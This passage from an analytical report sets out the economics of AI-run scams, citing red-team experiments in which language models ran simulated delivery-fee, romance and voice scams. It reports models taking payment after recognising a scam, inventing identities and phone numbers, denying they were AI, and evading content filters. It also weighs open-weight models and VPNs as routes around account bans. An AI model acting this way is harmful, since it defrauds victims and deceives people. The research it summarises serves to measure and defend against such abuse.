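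AI can hurt a scam if it improves only the opening message. Dark Reading noted that, by Herley's logic, mistakes and other red flags in an email make a scammer's work more efficient. A gang that polishes its emails with a chatbot but still pays people to answer the replies would attract more doubters and spend $20 on each. Polished emails become profitable once the gang automates the conversation as well.

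Schneier and Raghavan also expected scammers to combine chatbots with the personal files that data brokers sell. Better information would make filtering more profitable, even when people hold the conversations. If the scammer could tell viable from non-viable people 99% of the time instead of 90%, the share of viable people worth pursuing at $20 a conversation would rise from 5% to 59%. Scammers also have a reason to screen besides saving wages, because a defender posing as a victim can get them to reveal a bank account. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) includes this risk in its model of automated scams.

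If a scammer still needs a person to handle the payment, the filtering can move from the opening message into the conversation. When that person's time costs $20 a case and a victim is worth $2,000, at least 1 in 100 of the people the AI agent passes on must pay for the scammer to break even. The agent can question people for days at almost no cost and note who hesitates, whereas the sender of a Nigerian letter had to sort them with a few paragraphs. The opening message can then be entirely believable, so people who rely on clumsy wording to recognise a scam lose that warning.

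## What an AI-run scam conversation costs and how often it works

A scammer who pays 2 cents per conversation has little reason to be choosy about whom to talk to. The best evidence on whether short sales conversations by text are that cheap comes from Squire's simulated marketplace scam. Ten models played the seller, who offered free patio furniture and asked for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or $35 in advance and the rest on arrival. Squire did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

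Each model also played the buyer, in four versions. The credulous buyer pays once there is somewhere to send the money. The progressive buyer also wants a delivery date and terms that don't change. The cautious buyer dislikes paying in advance but accepts some reassurance, such as paying half now. The guarded buyer wants evidence of a real person they could find again if something went wrong.

Each model had 30 conversations with each version of the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, typically by the third turn. When the seller neither refused the role nor warned the buyer, the three easier buyers paid 87 to 92% of the time and the guarded buyer paid 21% of the time.

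| Model (maker) | Open-weight? | Payments in 120 conversations | Payments by the guarded buyer (of 30) | Cents per conversation | Cents per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | Yes | 104 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | Yes | 92 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Yes | 89 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| GLM (Z.ai) | Yes | 102 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | No | 78 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
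| Muse (Meta) | Yes | 58 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | Yes | 99 | 19 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | No | 90 | 0 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Opus (Anthropic) | No | 25 | 0 | 2.8 | 13.3 |
| Grok (xAI) | No | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | – |

GPT cost more than 50 times as much per conversation as DeepSeek and collected fewer payments. The prices cover both sides of the chat. A scammer would spend less because they would pay only for the seller's side.

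The price difference between models hardly matters to a scammer. If each payer is worth $35 and the remaining costs (a) are zero, the scam breaks even with GPT when about 1 replier in 860 pays, and with DeepSeek when 1 in 47,000 does. If each conversation also uses up 50 cents' worth of accounts, the scam breaks even when 1 replier in 65 pays with GPT and 1 in 70 with DeepSeek.

The models differed more with the guarded buyer. Sonnet, GPT and Opus agreed to take payment on delivery in 85 of their 90 conversations with this buyer. Nemotron and Qwen mostly stuck to their terms until the buyer left. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM invented the identity the buyer had asked for, and collected 46 of the 50 payments. Kimi gave a made-up phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid each time.

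The simulated buyer could not call that number because the chat was the only channel. A real buyer could, so a scammer would need a working phone line and someone or something to answer it, which would add to the cost of the scam.

The 61% payment rate can't substitute for q, the share of human repliers who pay. Squire told every buyer to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery, and the buyers' instructions mentioned a simulation. Because the same model played both parts, a high payment rate may reflect a persuasive seller or an easily persuaded buyer. The experiment does measure what such a conversation costs and which models will carry one out.

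### A simulated romance

*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a romance scam in an artificial online world. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), this world linked a dating service, a social network and webmail. The researchers gave 19 models ten attempts each and counted an attempt as successful if the agent emailed a request for a bank transfer that included payment details.

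The agents got that far in 21 of the 190 runs, all with open-weight models. Very small models couldn't complete the whole sequence, and the leading closed models generally stopped earlier. The researchers had programmed the targets to comply, so the 11% success rate measures how often an agent can and will carry out the steps. The rate is also an average over 19 very different models, whereas an attacker would try several and keep the ones that worked.

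A successful run cost about 20 cents in model use, and the average run about 30 cents. At that average, all 190 runs would have cost $57, or about $2.70 per transfer request. An attacker who has found a model that succeeds half the time at 20 cents a run would pay 40 cents per request.

Francis and colleagues estimate that moderately sized open-weight models cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. At 20 cents a run, the saving exceeds 90% if a person would cost more than $2 for the same work. Akshit, the compound worker who received $800 a month, earned $2 in a little over an hour. Whether the estimate holds depends on how productive the worker is and how long the conversation lasts.

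### What the human alternative costs

A worker at Akshit's wage who keeps two dozen four-day conversations going costs about $4.40 per conversation. At some compounds, each worker handles far more conversations. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He had four days to make each victim fall in love, and used software built on American AI models to chat with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a month.

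If Koorimannil kept 100 four-day conversations going at once, he would have finished about 750 a month, which comes to $1.07 each at his wage of $800 a month. An AI agent doing the same work for 20 cents per conversation would save 95% compared with the worker who cost $4.40, but only 81% compared with Koorimannil. Compounds that give their workers AI tools have therefore already achieved part of this saving. The same $800 spread over all 50,000 targets is 1.6 cents each, so he can have given most of them very little attention.

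These figures exclude the cost of food and guards, as well as the money managers recover by charging workers inflated prices for amenities. One insider told Gressel and colleagues about a bill for "breathing seaside air".

Some of the labour isn't conversation. In the Myanmar division where 87% of staff handled first contact and trust-building, even a free AI agent could cut the payroll by at most 87% if everyone earned the same, and by less if the remaining managers and launderers earn more than the staff it replaces. A 90% saving is plausible for the conversation itself but too high for the payroll of a compound organised like that one.

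### Why a long romance costs more than a quick sale

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A model has to process the whole conversation so far to write each reply, so a chat that is ten times as long can cost about 100 times as much.

If an AI agent and its victim each send n messages of T tokens, the agent reads about 2kT tokens before its kth reply and roughly n²T over the whole conversation. With 600 messages from each side over a month and 30 tokens per message, it reads about 10.8 million tokens. The 18,000 tokens it writes hardly affect the bill.

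An agent can avoid most of this reading by keeping notes. The agent that Gressel and colleagues built for their week-long experiment worked from a short summary of each past day and the most recent messages. If such an agent reads 3,000 tokens per reply, it reads 1.8 million tokens over a month of conversation.

The table applies two invented prices to both methods. For comparison, a human worker cost about $33 for a month-long conversation (see the first section).

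| Price per million tokens read | Agent rereads everything | Agent uses summaries |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $3.24 | $0.54 |
| $3.00 | $32.40 | $5.40 |

The AI agent costs as much as the worker with an expensive model and no summaries, and 98% less with a cheap model and summaries. These figures are rough. An agent also uses the model to write the summaries and to decide whether to revive a silent chat, which raises the cost, but some companies charge less for text the model has recently processed.

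For a month-long romance, c2 is between 50 cents and a few dollars if the scammer is careful. That is much more than Squire's 1.5 cents but very little for a scam that takes thousands of dollars from a victim. If each payer yields $3,000 and a is zero, conversations that cost $3.24 each break even when about 1 in 930 ends in payment, compared with 1 in 90 for the worker.

### Phone calls

Speech adds another cost, first measured in 2024. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a web browser and tried five scams five times each, with a researcher playing a gullible victim on the phone. The agents had to complete each theft on a real website, for example by transferring money out of a bank account. They succeeded in 36% of attempts, and many of the failures came from mishearing a username or password.

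A successful call cost between 12 cents, for a cryptocurrency transfer, and $2.51, for a bank transfer. The bank transfer was expensive mainly because the agent had to read the code of large web pages. The other four scams cost 6 to 15 cents per minute of conversation, while a compound worker on Akshit's wage costs about 3 cents a minute. At 2024 prices, replacing that worker with the agent on calls would have lost money.

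Failed calls add to the cost of each success. Only one of the five attempted bank transfers succeeded, so if all five cost the same, that success cost over $12. Fang and colleagues left persuasion out of the experiment, so their success rates don't measure how many people would hand over a password. The technology has also changed a great deal in two years, and today's costs may be much lower.

### Tests on people

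Researchers have to test real people to estimate how many would comply. Squire lists several studies of AI-written phishing. In one from 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested automated spear phishing, which uses emails tailored to the recipient, on human subjects. But an email is a single message, while a romance scammer has to keep someone's trust for days or weeks.

Gressel and colleagues ran a study closer to a real scam. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, to expect to spend a week getting to know two people online. One was actually an AI agent running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was a person from the university with six hours of training. Both worked from a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, and the volunteers had to text each of them for at least 15 minutes a day. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a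 harmless app.

Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished it. Among them, 10 (46%) installed the app that the AI agent recommended and 4 (18%) installed the one the human recommended.

With so few people, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method) are 27% to 65% for the AI agent and 7% to 39% for the human partners. Because every volunteer received both requests, it is fairer to compare only those who agreed to one request but not the other. If all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI agent, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If three of the four did, the p-value is 0.07, and if none did, it is 0.18. Gressel and colleagues describe the difference as significant, but one volunteer choosing differently could make it non-significant.

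The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the AI agent recommended a productivity app and had mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve the app. The choice of app or the story about the friend may explain some of the gap.

The evidence on trust is somewhat stronger. The volunteers rated the AI agent higher on a combined trust score (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and a sense of connection, but could have been due to chance for reliability and trust in the online setting. The volunteers also sent the agent 70 to 80% of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener.

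The human partners were also beginners. Real scammers have months of practice, and their managers may beat them if they miss a target. The experiment shows that an AI agent can outperform briefly trained university staff at making friends by text, which is easier than outperforming a scam compound's best workers.

Installing a free app is also much easier than sending money. On Storm's websites, about 1 visitor in 12 ran a free program, while 1 in 376 tried to buy drugs. If compliance dropped by the same factor here, 46% would become about 1.5%. The factor could be different, but the example shows how large the gap can be. The study also couldn't measure how many people would have stopped replying, since the volunteers had agreed to chat every day.

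Reports from real operations don't show how often these scams work. Anthropic counted 4,700 AI personas that had interacted with 25,000 people on fake dating apps, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, but that count doesn't show what share of those people paid.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what it costs to get a reply. If replies are nearly free, an AI agent that costs a tenth as much as a worker needs only a tenth of the worker's payment rate to earn the same return on each dollar spent on conversation. Even the low end of the range in Gressel's experiment would be high enough for that.

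When leads are expensive, a less persuasive AI agent can lose a scam operation more money than it saves. The Israeli-European call-centre network earned about $760 to $830 per registration before paying its callers. If an AI agent persuaded half as many people to pay, the network would earn about $400 less per registration, many times what it would save by replacing a caller for an hour or two. An operation that pays heavily for leads therefore has a good reason to keep skilled callers until AI agents match them at getting money, while a newcomer who contacts strangers at random does not.

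### What refusals do to the price

A model that refuses a share s of conversations raises the cost of each completed one to about c2/(1 − s). In Squire's experiment, Kimi refused or warned the buyer in 13 of 120 conversations, which adds about 12% to the cost. Muse gave warnings that ended the sale in 55, which adds 85%. When a model warns the target, the scammer also loses someone who may have been expensive to find, whereas after a refusal the scammer can pass the chat to another model.

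Grok refused all 120 times, so a scammer could not have bought the conversation from it at any price under the test's conditions. But a scammer can choose among models, so the price that matters is that of the cheapest model that complies and is good enough. If OpenAI and Anthropic had made GPT, Sonnet and Opus refuse every time, a scammer who switched from GPT to DeepSeek would have paid about 98% less per conversation and collected more payments from the simulated buyers.

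No closed model sent the request for a bank transfer in the romance experiment, but GPT and Sonnet collected 168 payments for furniture. One likely reason is that a delivery fee looks much like part of an honest sale. Asking GPT to reason for longer didn't prevent this. It took payment in all 30 conversations with the three easier buyers, though in none of the ten with the guarded one.

Recognising a scam helped, but not reliably. In 472 of Squire's conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages identified a possible scam. The buyer kept the money in 339 of these and paid in the other 133. Sonnet took payment in 65 of the 105 conversations where it had recognised the scam, in one case after reasoning, "I do intend to deliver".

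The early weeks of a romance scam are harder to recognise, because they consist of friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial romance dialogues, from before any request for money, through three content filters. None of the filters correctly identified any of the dialogues, and the few flags they raised were for harmless remarks. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of a comparison set of tax scams. When the researchers also asked three commercial models playing human characters whether they were AI, the models denied it every time.

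If people take over when it's time to ask for money, the company that runs the model may see only the friendly part of the conversation. The models in the romance experiment had to make the request themselves, so closed models were given more content that could trigger a refusal than they would be in a scam compound where senior staff handle the payments.

### What account bans add

Banning scammers' AI accounts raises their costs in the same way as closing their fake profiles does. If a replacement account costs $20 (an invented price), it adds 2 cents to the cost of each conversation if it lasts for 1,000 conversations, and $2 if it lasts for ten.

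Bans can't cost a scammer more than the closed model's advantage over the best open-weight model, because the scammer can switch. Suppose each victim who pays is worth $3,000, and the closed model gets one more victim to pay per 1,000 conversations. That advantage is worth $3 per conversation. If both models cost the same to run, the scammer will tolerate bans that add less than $3 per conversation and switch if they add more. If the open-weight model is just as persuasive, even a small extra cost makes the scammer switch, and the scam continues at the same or lower cost.

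Many scammers evidently still find closed models worth the trouble. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 on reported using ChatGPT every day, 30 of them through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Another edition of Kinetz's story, the Associated Press' *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), reports that specialised scam software relied chiefly on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Buyers of that software took in tens of millions of dollars. Insiders also had orders to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. That fear is a reason to avoid a Chinese company's online service, but not a downloaded model that runs on the scammer's own computer.

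Running an AI scam conversation doesn't take special equipment. For *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026), researchers used an open-weight Qwen model on consumer graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory. They generated artificial scam dialogues to train detectors of smishing, or phishing by text message, and chose this setup partly because each additional conversation had "zero marginal cost", though it does use electricity. If a card costs $1,000, lasts for a year of constant use and draws 300 watts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, buying and running it costs about 16 cents an hour, less than a tenth of Akshit's pay. A model that fits on such a card may be too weak to run a whole scam alone, as the smallest models were in the romance experiment, but a scammer can rent a larger one from an independent host for the fractions of a cent that Squire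 paid.

Bans still help defenders by interrupting scams in progress. The banned accounts can also reveal victims, methods and payment details, which the AI company can pass to banks and the police. A scammer who moves to a private open-weight model no longer leaves those records with an AI company. No one has yet measured how often banned scammers make that move or how much money they lose in the meantime. EconoTimes reports that Francis and colleagues listed account bans among the conditions to test next, along with longer conversations and less compliant targets.

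## Which scams become profitable

The share of repliers who must pay before a scam makes money depends on what each payer is worth and what each conversation costs. Leaving aside the cost of getting the reply, the scammer breaks even when the average income from a reply, qV, equals the cost of handling it, c2 + a. The break-even payment rate, q∗, is therefore

**q∗ = (c2 + a) / V**

### A $70 delivery fee

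Suppose a real scammer keeps the whole $70 fee from Squire's furniture scam and spends 50 cents per conversation on accounts and similar expenses (a). A person costs $3 per conversation, and an AI agent costs 1 cent, slightly less than Squire's average.

With human staff, each reply costs $3.50, so the scam breaks even if 5% of repliers pay. With the AI agent, each reply costs 51 cents, and the scam breaks even if about 0.73% pay, or 1 in 137. Because a accounts for about 50 of those 51 cents, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.014%, or 1 in 7,000, if a were zero. Halving the price of the AI agent would lower the rate only from 0.73% to 0.72%, while halving a would lower it to about 0.37%.

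AI turns a loss into a profit only if the real payment rate is between 0.7% and 5%. At 2%, for example, 1,000 replies bring in $1,400 and cost $3,500 to handle with human staff or $510 with AI. Above 5%, the scam is already profitable with human staff, and below 0.7% it loses money even with AI.

The real rate is unknown. About 0.27% of visitors to Storm's pharmacy tried to buy something. At that rate, a reply would be worth 19 cents, and the furniture scam would be profitable only if a were below 18 cents. In the leaked call-centre files, about 7% of people who registered made a deposit, which would be enough to pay human staff. Neither group closely matches people who reply to the scam, since Storm's visitors had nobody to talk to and the call centres' customers had left a phone number.

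The formula also leaves out the cost of first messages. If each one costs 1 cent and 2% of people reply, every reply costs another 50 cents, and the AI agent's break-even rate doubles to 1.4%. A marketplace seller can avoid this cost because buyers come to the listing, but the listing has to stay up long enough for them to find it.

### Other scams compared

| Scam | V | a | c2, person | c2, AI | q∗ with people | q∗ with AI | q∗ with AI if a = 0 |
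|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery fee | $70 | $0.50 | $3 | $0.01 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.014% |
| Month-long romance | $2,000 | $5 | $33 | $0.54 | 1.9% | 0.28% | 0.03% |
| Month-long investment scam | $10,000 | $5 | $33 | $0.54 | 0.4% | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Extortion with stolen files | $1,000 | $10 | $17 | $0.67 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.07% |
| Dating app with fake people | $20 | $1 | $1.40 | $0.09 | 12% | 5.4% | 0.4% |

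The assumptions are as follows:

- Delivery fee: V is the price in Squire's experiment. The cost of a person and the value of a are invented.
- Romance: V is close to the $2,020 per person that the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, gives for romance scams. The conversation costs are the earlier estimates for a compound worker and for a cheap model that works from summaries. The value of a is invented and would fit a $100 identity that lasts for 20 conversations.
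- Investment: V is slightly less than the leaked call-centre network kept from each depositor. The costs are the same as for romance.
- Extortion: V and a are invented. For comparison, losses average $1,374 per extortion complaint in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. A compound worker spends ten seconds on each of 3,300 emails, and the AI cost comes from Carlini and colleagues' cheapest models. Here q is the share of all targets who pay.
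- Dating app: V and a are invented. Each user exchanges 94 messages. A compound worker takes 30 seconds over each, and an AI agent reads 3,000 tokens for each at 30 cents per million.

AI cuts the break-even rate by a factor of about seven for the delivery fee and the two long scams, and by a factor of two or three for the others. In every row, a makes up at least 90% of the cost of an AI-run conversation. That share depends partly on the guesses for a, but the conclusion would change only if those guesses were far too high. In the romance scam, a would have to be below 54 cents, rather than the assumed $5, for the AI agent to be the larger expense.

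V is the other large uncertainty. The average loss in romance scam complaints to the FBI is about $40,100, twenty times the FTC's figure. If V is that high, a scam compound would break even with fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations ending in payment, so it would hardly need AI to be profitable.

The average loss to a scam depends heavily on a few people who lose very large sums. Quartz (2026) reports that about 1 million people complained to the FTC about imposter scams in 2025, that roughly four in five had lost nothing, and that the median loss among the rest was $700. Total losses were $3.5 billion, so the mean loss among those who lost money was about $17,500, or 25 times the median.

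A large operation can expect to earn about the mean from each victim, because it finds enough victims to include some of the rare rich ones. Someone who finds three victims will probably make closer to $700 from each. Cheap conversation therefore also helps small operators by letting them talk to enough people to have a chance of a very large payment.

### Extortion for ordinary people

Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. The same threat works on most people because they want their files back. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models make it practical to tailor the threat to each victim by finding what that person would pay most to keep private in their stolen files. Mistakes matter little to such an attacker, who loses about a tenth of the income if the model gets one victim in ten wrong.

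This was only partly true in 2025, according to the paper's own cost figures. The cheap models were good at finding passwords, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more expensive model, reliably spotted the Enron executive's affair. Running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee, slightly more than the $17 for a compound worker in the table. The break-even rate would be 3%, and AI would have no advantage over cheap human readers.

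Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. They expected this to change because GPT-4o mini cost less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 and was better at finding passwords. If the price of Sonnet's abilities fell as much, the $20 would drop to 20 cents. The attacker would still have to break into each victim's device or account, and the $10 allowed for that in the table keeps the break-even rate at about 1%.

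The best-documented case so far involved large victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, and to set ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 based on their finances. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. Even at the lowest demand, the criminal could have spent $1,000 on human labour per victim and broken even if 1 in 75 paid. Such targets would therefore have been worth attacking without AI, although AI let one person do a team's work.

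The same is probably true of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payment. Losses reported to the FBI averaged $123,000 per complaint in 2025, enough to pay for days of research on each company. Total losses were only 3% higher than in 2023. If AI greatly expands tailored attacks, the new targets are more likely to be people from whom criminals could expect too little money to justify manual research.

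### An app that sells the conversation

A romance scammer spends weeks on friendly chat before asking for money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that charged for the chat itself. It ran more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertised them as fully human, although AI personas running on Claude made up about three-quarters of the profiles. Users had a quota of messages and matches, which they refilled with coins bought in the app.

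The studio recruited real people to do what Claude couldn't, mainly make live video calls and follow users back on social media. It paid them for each call, follow and message, and another AI model suggested replies for them to choose from. The recruits' profiles appeared in the same feed as the fake ones, so a sceptical user might talk to a real person and stop worrying about the other profiles.

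Over two weeks in April 2026, the network's more than 4,700 personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages in chats with at least 25,000 people. That is an average of at most 94 messages per user, or about seven a day, though many users could have left after a few messages while a few talked for hours. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character.

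We can't tell whether the studio made money, because Anthropic gives no figures for how many users bought coins, how much they spent, or what the studio paid for advertising, gig workers and access to Claude through resellers. Under the table's assumptions, the model would have cost about $2,100 for the two weeks, and about 1,360 of the 25,000 users would have had to spend $20 each to cover all costs. At $3 per million tokens, the model would have cost about $21,000, and about 2,300 users would have had to spend $20 each.

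The size of the network suggests that its owners expected a profit, but new apps often lose money while they grow. Figures for other operations are also incomplete. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that a ChatGPT-assisted dating scam aimed at Indonesian men defrauded hundreds of victims a month, but not how much they lost.

### Competition among scammers

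A scam that is profitable for one person attracts others. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, applied this idea to phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords. They borrowed a model from the economics of fishing. Let X be the money that phishers could steal, f(X) the rate at which it would grow if left alone, and H the amount they take. The pool changes at the rate

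**dX/dt = f(X) − m·H**

The factor m is at least 1, because each stolen dollar can remove more than a dollar from the pool as victims become careful with the rest of their money. If phishers take money from the pool faster than it is replaced, the pool shrinks and each phisher steals less. Nobody can keep newcomers out, so Herley and Florêncio argue that they keep arriving until the average phisher earns no more than in another low-skill job.

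Suppose a single team of scammers would take in about $100,000 a month, and each team at work lowers every team's monthly take by $1,000. If a team costs $40,000 a month to run, new teams join until there are 60, when each takes in $40,000 and makes no profit. A gang that controlled every team would stop at 30 and make a total profit of $900,000 a month. The table shows what happens when anyone can join.

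| Monthly cost of a team | Number of teams | Total stolen per month | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 20 | $1.6 million | None |
| $40,000 | 60 | $2.4 million | None |
| $10,000 | 90 | $0.9 million | None |

From the second row to the third, scamming gets cheaper, the number of scammers rises by half, and they steal less than half as much. Herley and Florêncio thought that phishing had reached this stage. One survey found that about two-thirds of Americans had already received phishing emails, which left few untouched victims. On this view, a flood of AI-run scams could be a sign that each one earns very little.

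But cheaper scamming raises the total stolen between the first row and the second. Herley and Florêncio allow for this when costs are too high for scammers to exploit the whole pool, or when something keeps newcomers out. Phishing was cheap and easy to start in 2008, but a romance scam needed a month of human labour and often a guarded compound. AI could therefore increase the total stolen through conversation for some time before competition reduces it.

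AI may also enlarge the pool of potential victims, because a scammer who can answer questions in any language can reach people who would have ignored a badly translated email. Profits also take time to disappear. Herley and Florêncio cite English privateers who began robbing Spanish and French ships in 1625 and earned unusually high returns for about four years before competition lowered them. Newcomers can keep a losing business going for years if they believe stories about easy money, and experienced criminals can earn more by selling tools to these newcomers than by running scams.

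Even where competition lowers the amount stolen, other harm can grow. The number of teams rises at every step in the last table, and so does the number of people who lose time or stop trusting strangers' messages. Herley and Florêncio considered the loss of trust in email and online shopping more important than the stolen money.

Herley and Florêncio's evidence that phishing paid badly is weaker than their argument. They estimated annual US losses of $61 million by multiplying about 305,000 compromised accounts by a median loss of $200. But the criminals' total income depends on the mean loss, which was $886 in the same survey and would put annual losses at about $270 million. They rejected the mean because a few exaggerated reports can inflate it. That is a fair objection, but the median also leaves out real large losses. They warned that their estimate could be wrong by a factor of two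 or more.

### What the official figures can show

If AI is making less lucrative victims worth pursuing, the number of victims should grow faster than the money lost. The FBI complaints for 2025 fit that pattern for some scams but not others.

| Type of complaint | Complaints in 2025 (change from 2024) | Losses (change) | Loss per complaint (change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 (+52%) | $8.65 billion (+32%) | $118,500 (−14%) |
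| Romance | 23,159 (+29%) | $929 million (+38%) | $40,100 (+7%) |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 (+87%) | $798 million (+97%) | $24,600 (+5%) |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | 56,478 (+14%) | $503 million (−36%) | $8,900 (−44%) |
| Extortion | 89,129 (+3%) | $122 million (−14%) | $1,400 (−17%) |

The drop for non-delivery is weak evidence, because 2024 was an unusually bad year and the average was still higher than in 2023. British figures for investment scams moved in the opposite direction. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, counted 26% more cases in 2025 and 40% higher losses, so the average loss rose by about 11%. Romance scam cases and losses both rose by just over a fifth. Cases in which criminals posed as banks, the police or other organisations fell by 11%, although these scams also depend on conversation.

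Large losses are growing sharply in the United States too. Americans reported losing a record $15.9 billion in 2025, and an FTC official attributed part of that total to an increase in losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. This fits the table of break-even rates, in which AI makes both small scams and long investment scams cheaper to run.

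Some figures show thefts getting smaller, but AI may have little to do with it. Payment Expert (2026) describes a "high-volume, low-value model" in British unauthorised fraud, where cases rose while losses fell 5%. Most of this is card fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment without the victim's consent. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports more frequent but smaller frauds in early 2026, averaging £676. Firms told the organisation that fraud was growing roughly in line with the number of payments.

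The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report. It counted 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses, and romance scams for only $19 million, from 626 complaints.

These numbers are a poor measure of persuasive agents. They depend on victims mentioning AI, and someone who mistook a chatbot for a person has no reason to mention it. They also include cloned voices and fake celebrity videos, which don't require a conversation with an AI. They cover only one year, so they can't be used to identify a trend.

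The FBI compares the $632 million with more than $8 billion in total investment losses and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI was involved. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because it would be the same if most scammers used little AI. Gressel and colleagues' interviews support the conclusion better, because all 34 insiders they asked about AI used ChatGPT every day.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, and that AI-enabled fraud cost them $6.3 billion. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI figure seems to be the FBI's scaled up for under-reporting. If so, it has the same uncertainty about which scams used AI.

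Small scams are the hardest to see in these totals. If a million Americans each lost $70 to a delivery-fee scam and reported it to the FBI, the number of complaints would double, but reported losses would rise by only about a third of 1%. Few people would probably report a $70 loss. British bank data from UK Finance show small losses better. Purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, made up 71% of the cases in which victims sent the money themselves, but only about a fifth of the losses. Losses from purchase scams rose 20% in 2025, but UK Finance does not record how many of the sellers were AI agents.

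## Political persuasion by chatbot and the cost per changed mind

Someone who wants to swing an election has no sales to count. The first section measured such attackers by their cost per result, which for political persuasion becomes

**cost per changed mind = (k + c2) / s**

- **k** is the cost of getting one person into a conversation and keeping their attention. It includes first messages that nobody answers and the accounts that send them.
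- **c2** is still the cost of the conversation itself.
- **s** is the share of those people whose view changes and stays changed.

For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people typed at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about 5 cents in computing. In a separate survey experiment, a chat raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured five weeks later. If people who came through the ads responded the same way, each changed mind cost about $74 ($3.68 / 0.05).

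The table keeps k and s fixed and varies only who does the talking.

| Who holds the conversation | c2 | k + c2 | Cost per changed mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the invented $5 price | $5.00 | $8.63 | $173 |
| A worker on a scam compound's wage, for ten minutes | $0.30 | $3.93 | $79 |
| The chatbot | $0.05 | $3.68 | $74 |
| A chatbot 100 times cheaper | $0.0005 | $3.63 | $73 |

Replacing the $5 staff cuts the total cost by more than half, but reducing c2 another hundredfold saves only a dollar. A propagandist who already pays people $2 an hour would save about 6% by switching to AI.

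### How many minds a conversation changes

The 5% comes from an experiment with 5,198 people, some of whom chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Support rose by about 13 points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher worked equally well. In a second experiment covering three issues, Chen and colleagues compared a newer Claude model with real 30- to 60-second campaign ads and again found no advantage for the chatbot.

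*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive chat. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point.

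Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, and support for that candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, reports shifts of roughly 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles when the chatbot backed the candidate they liked less.

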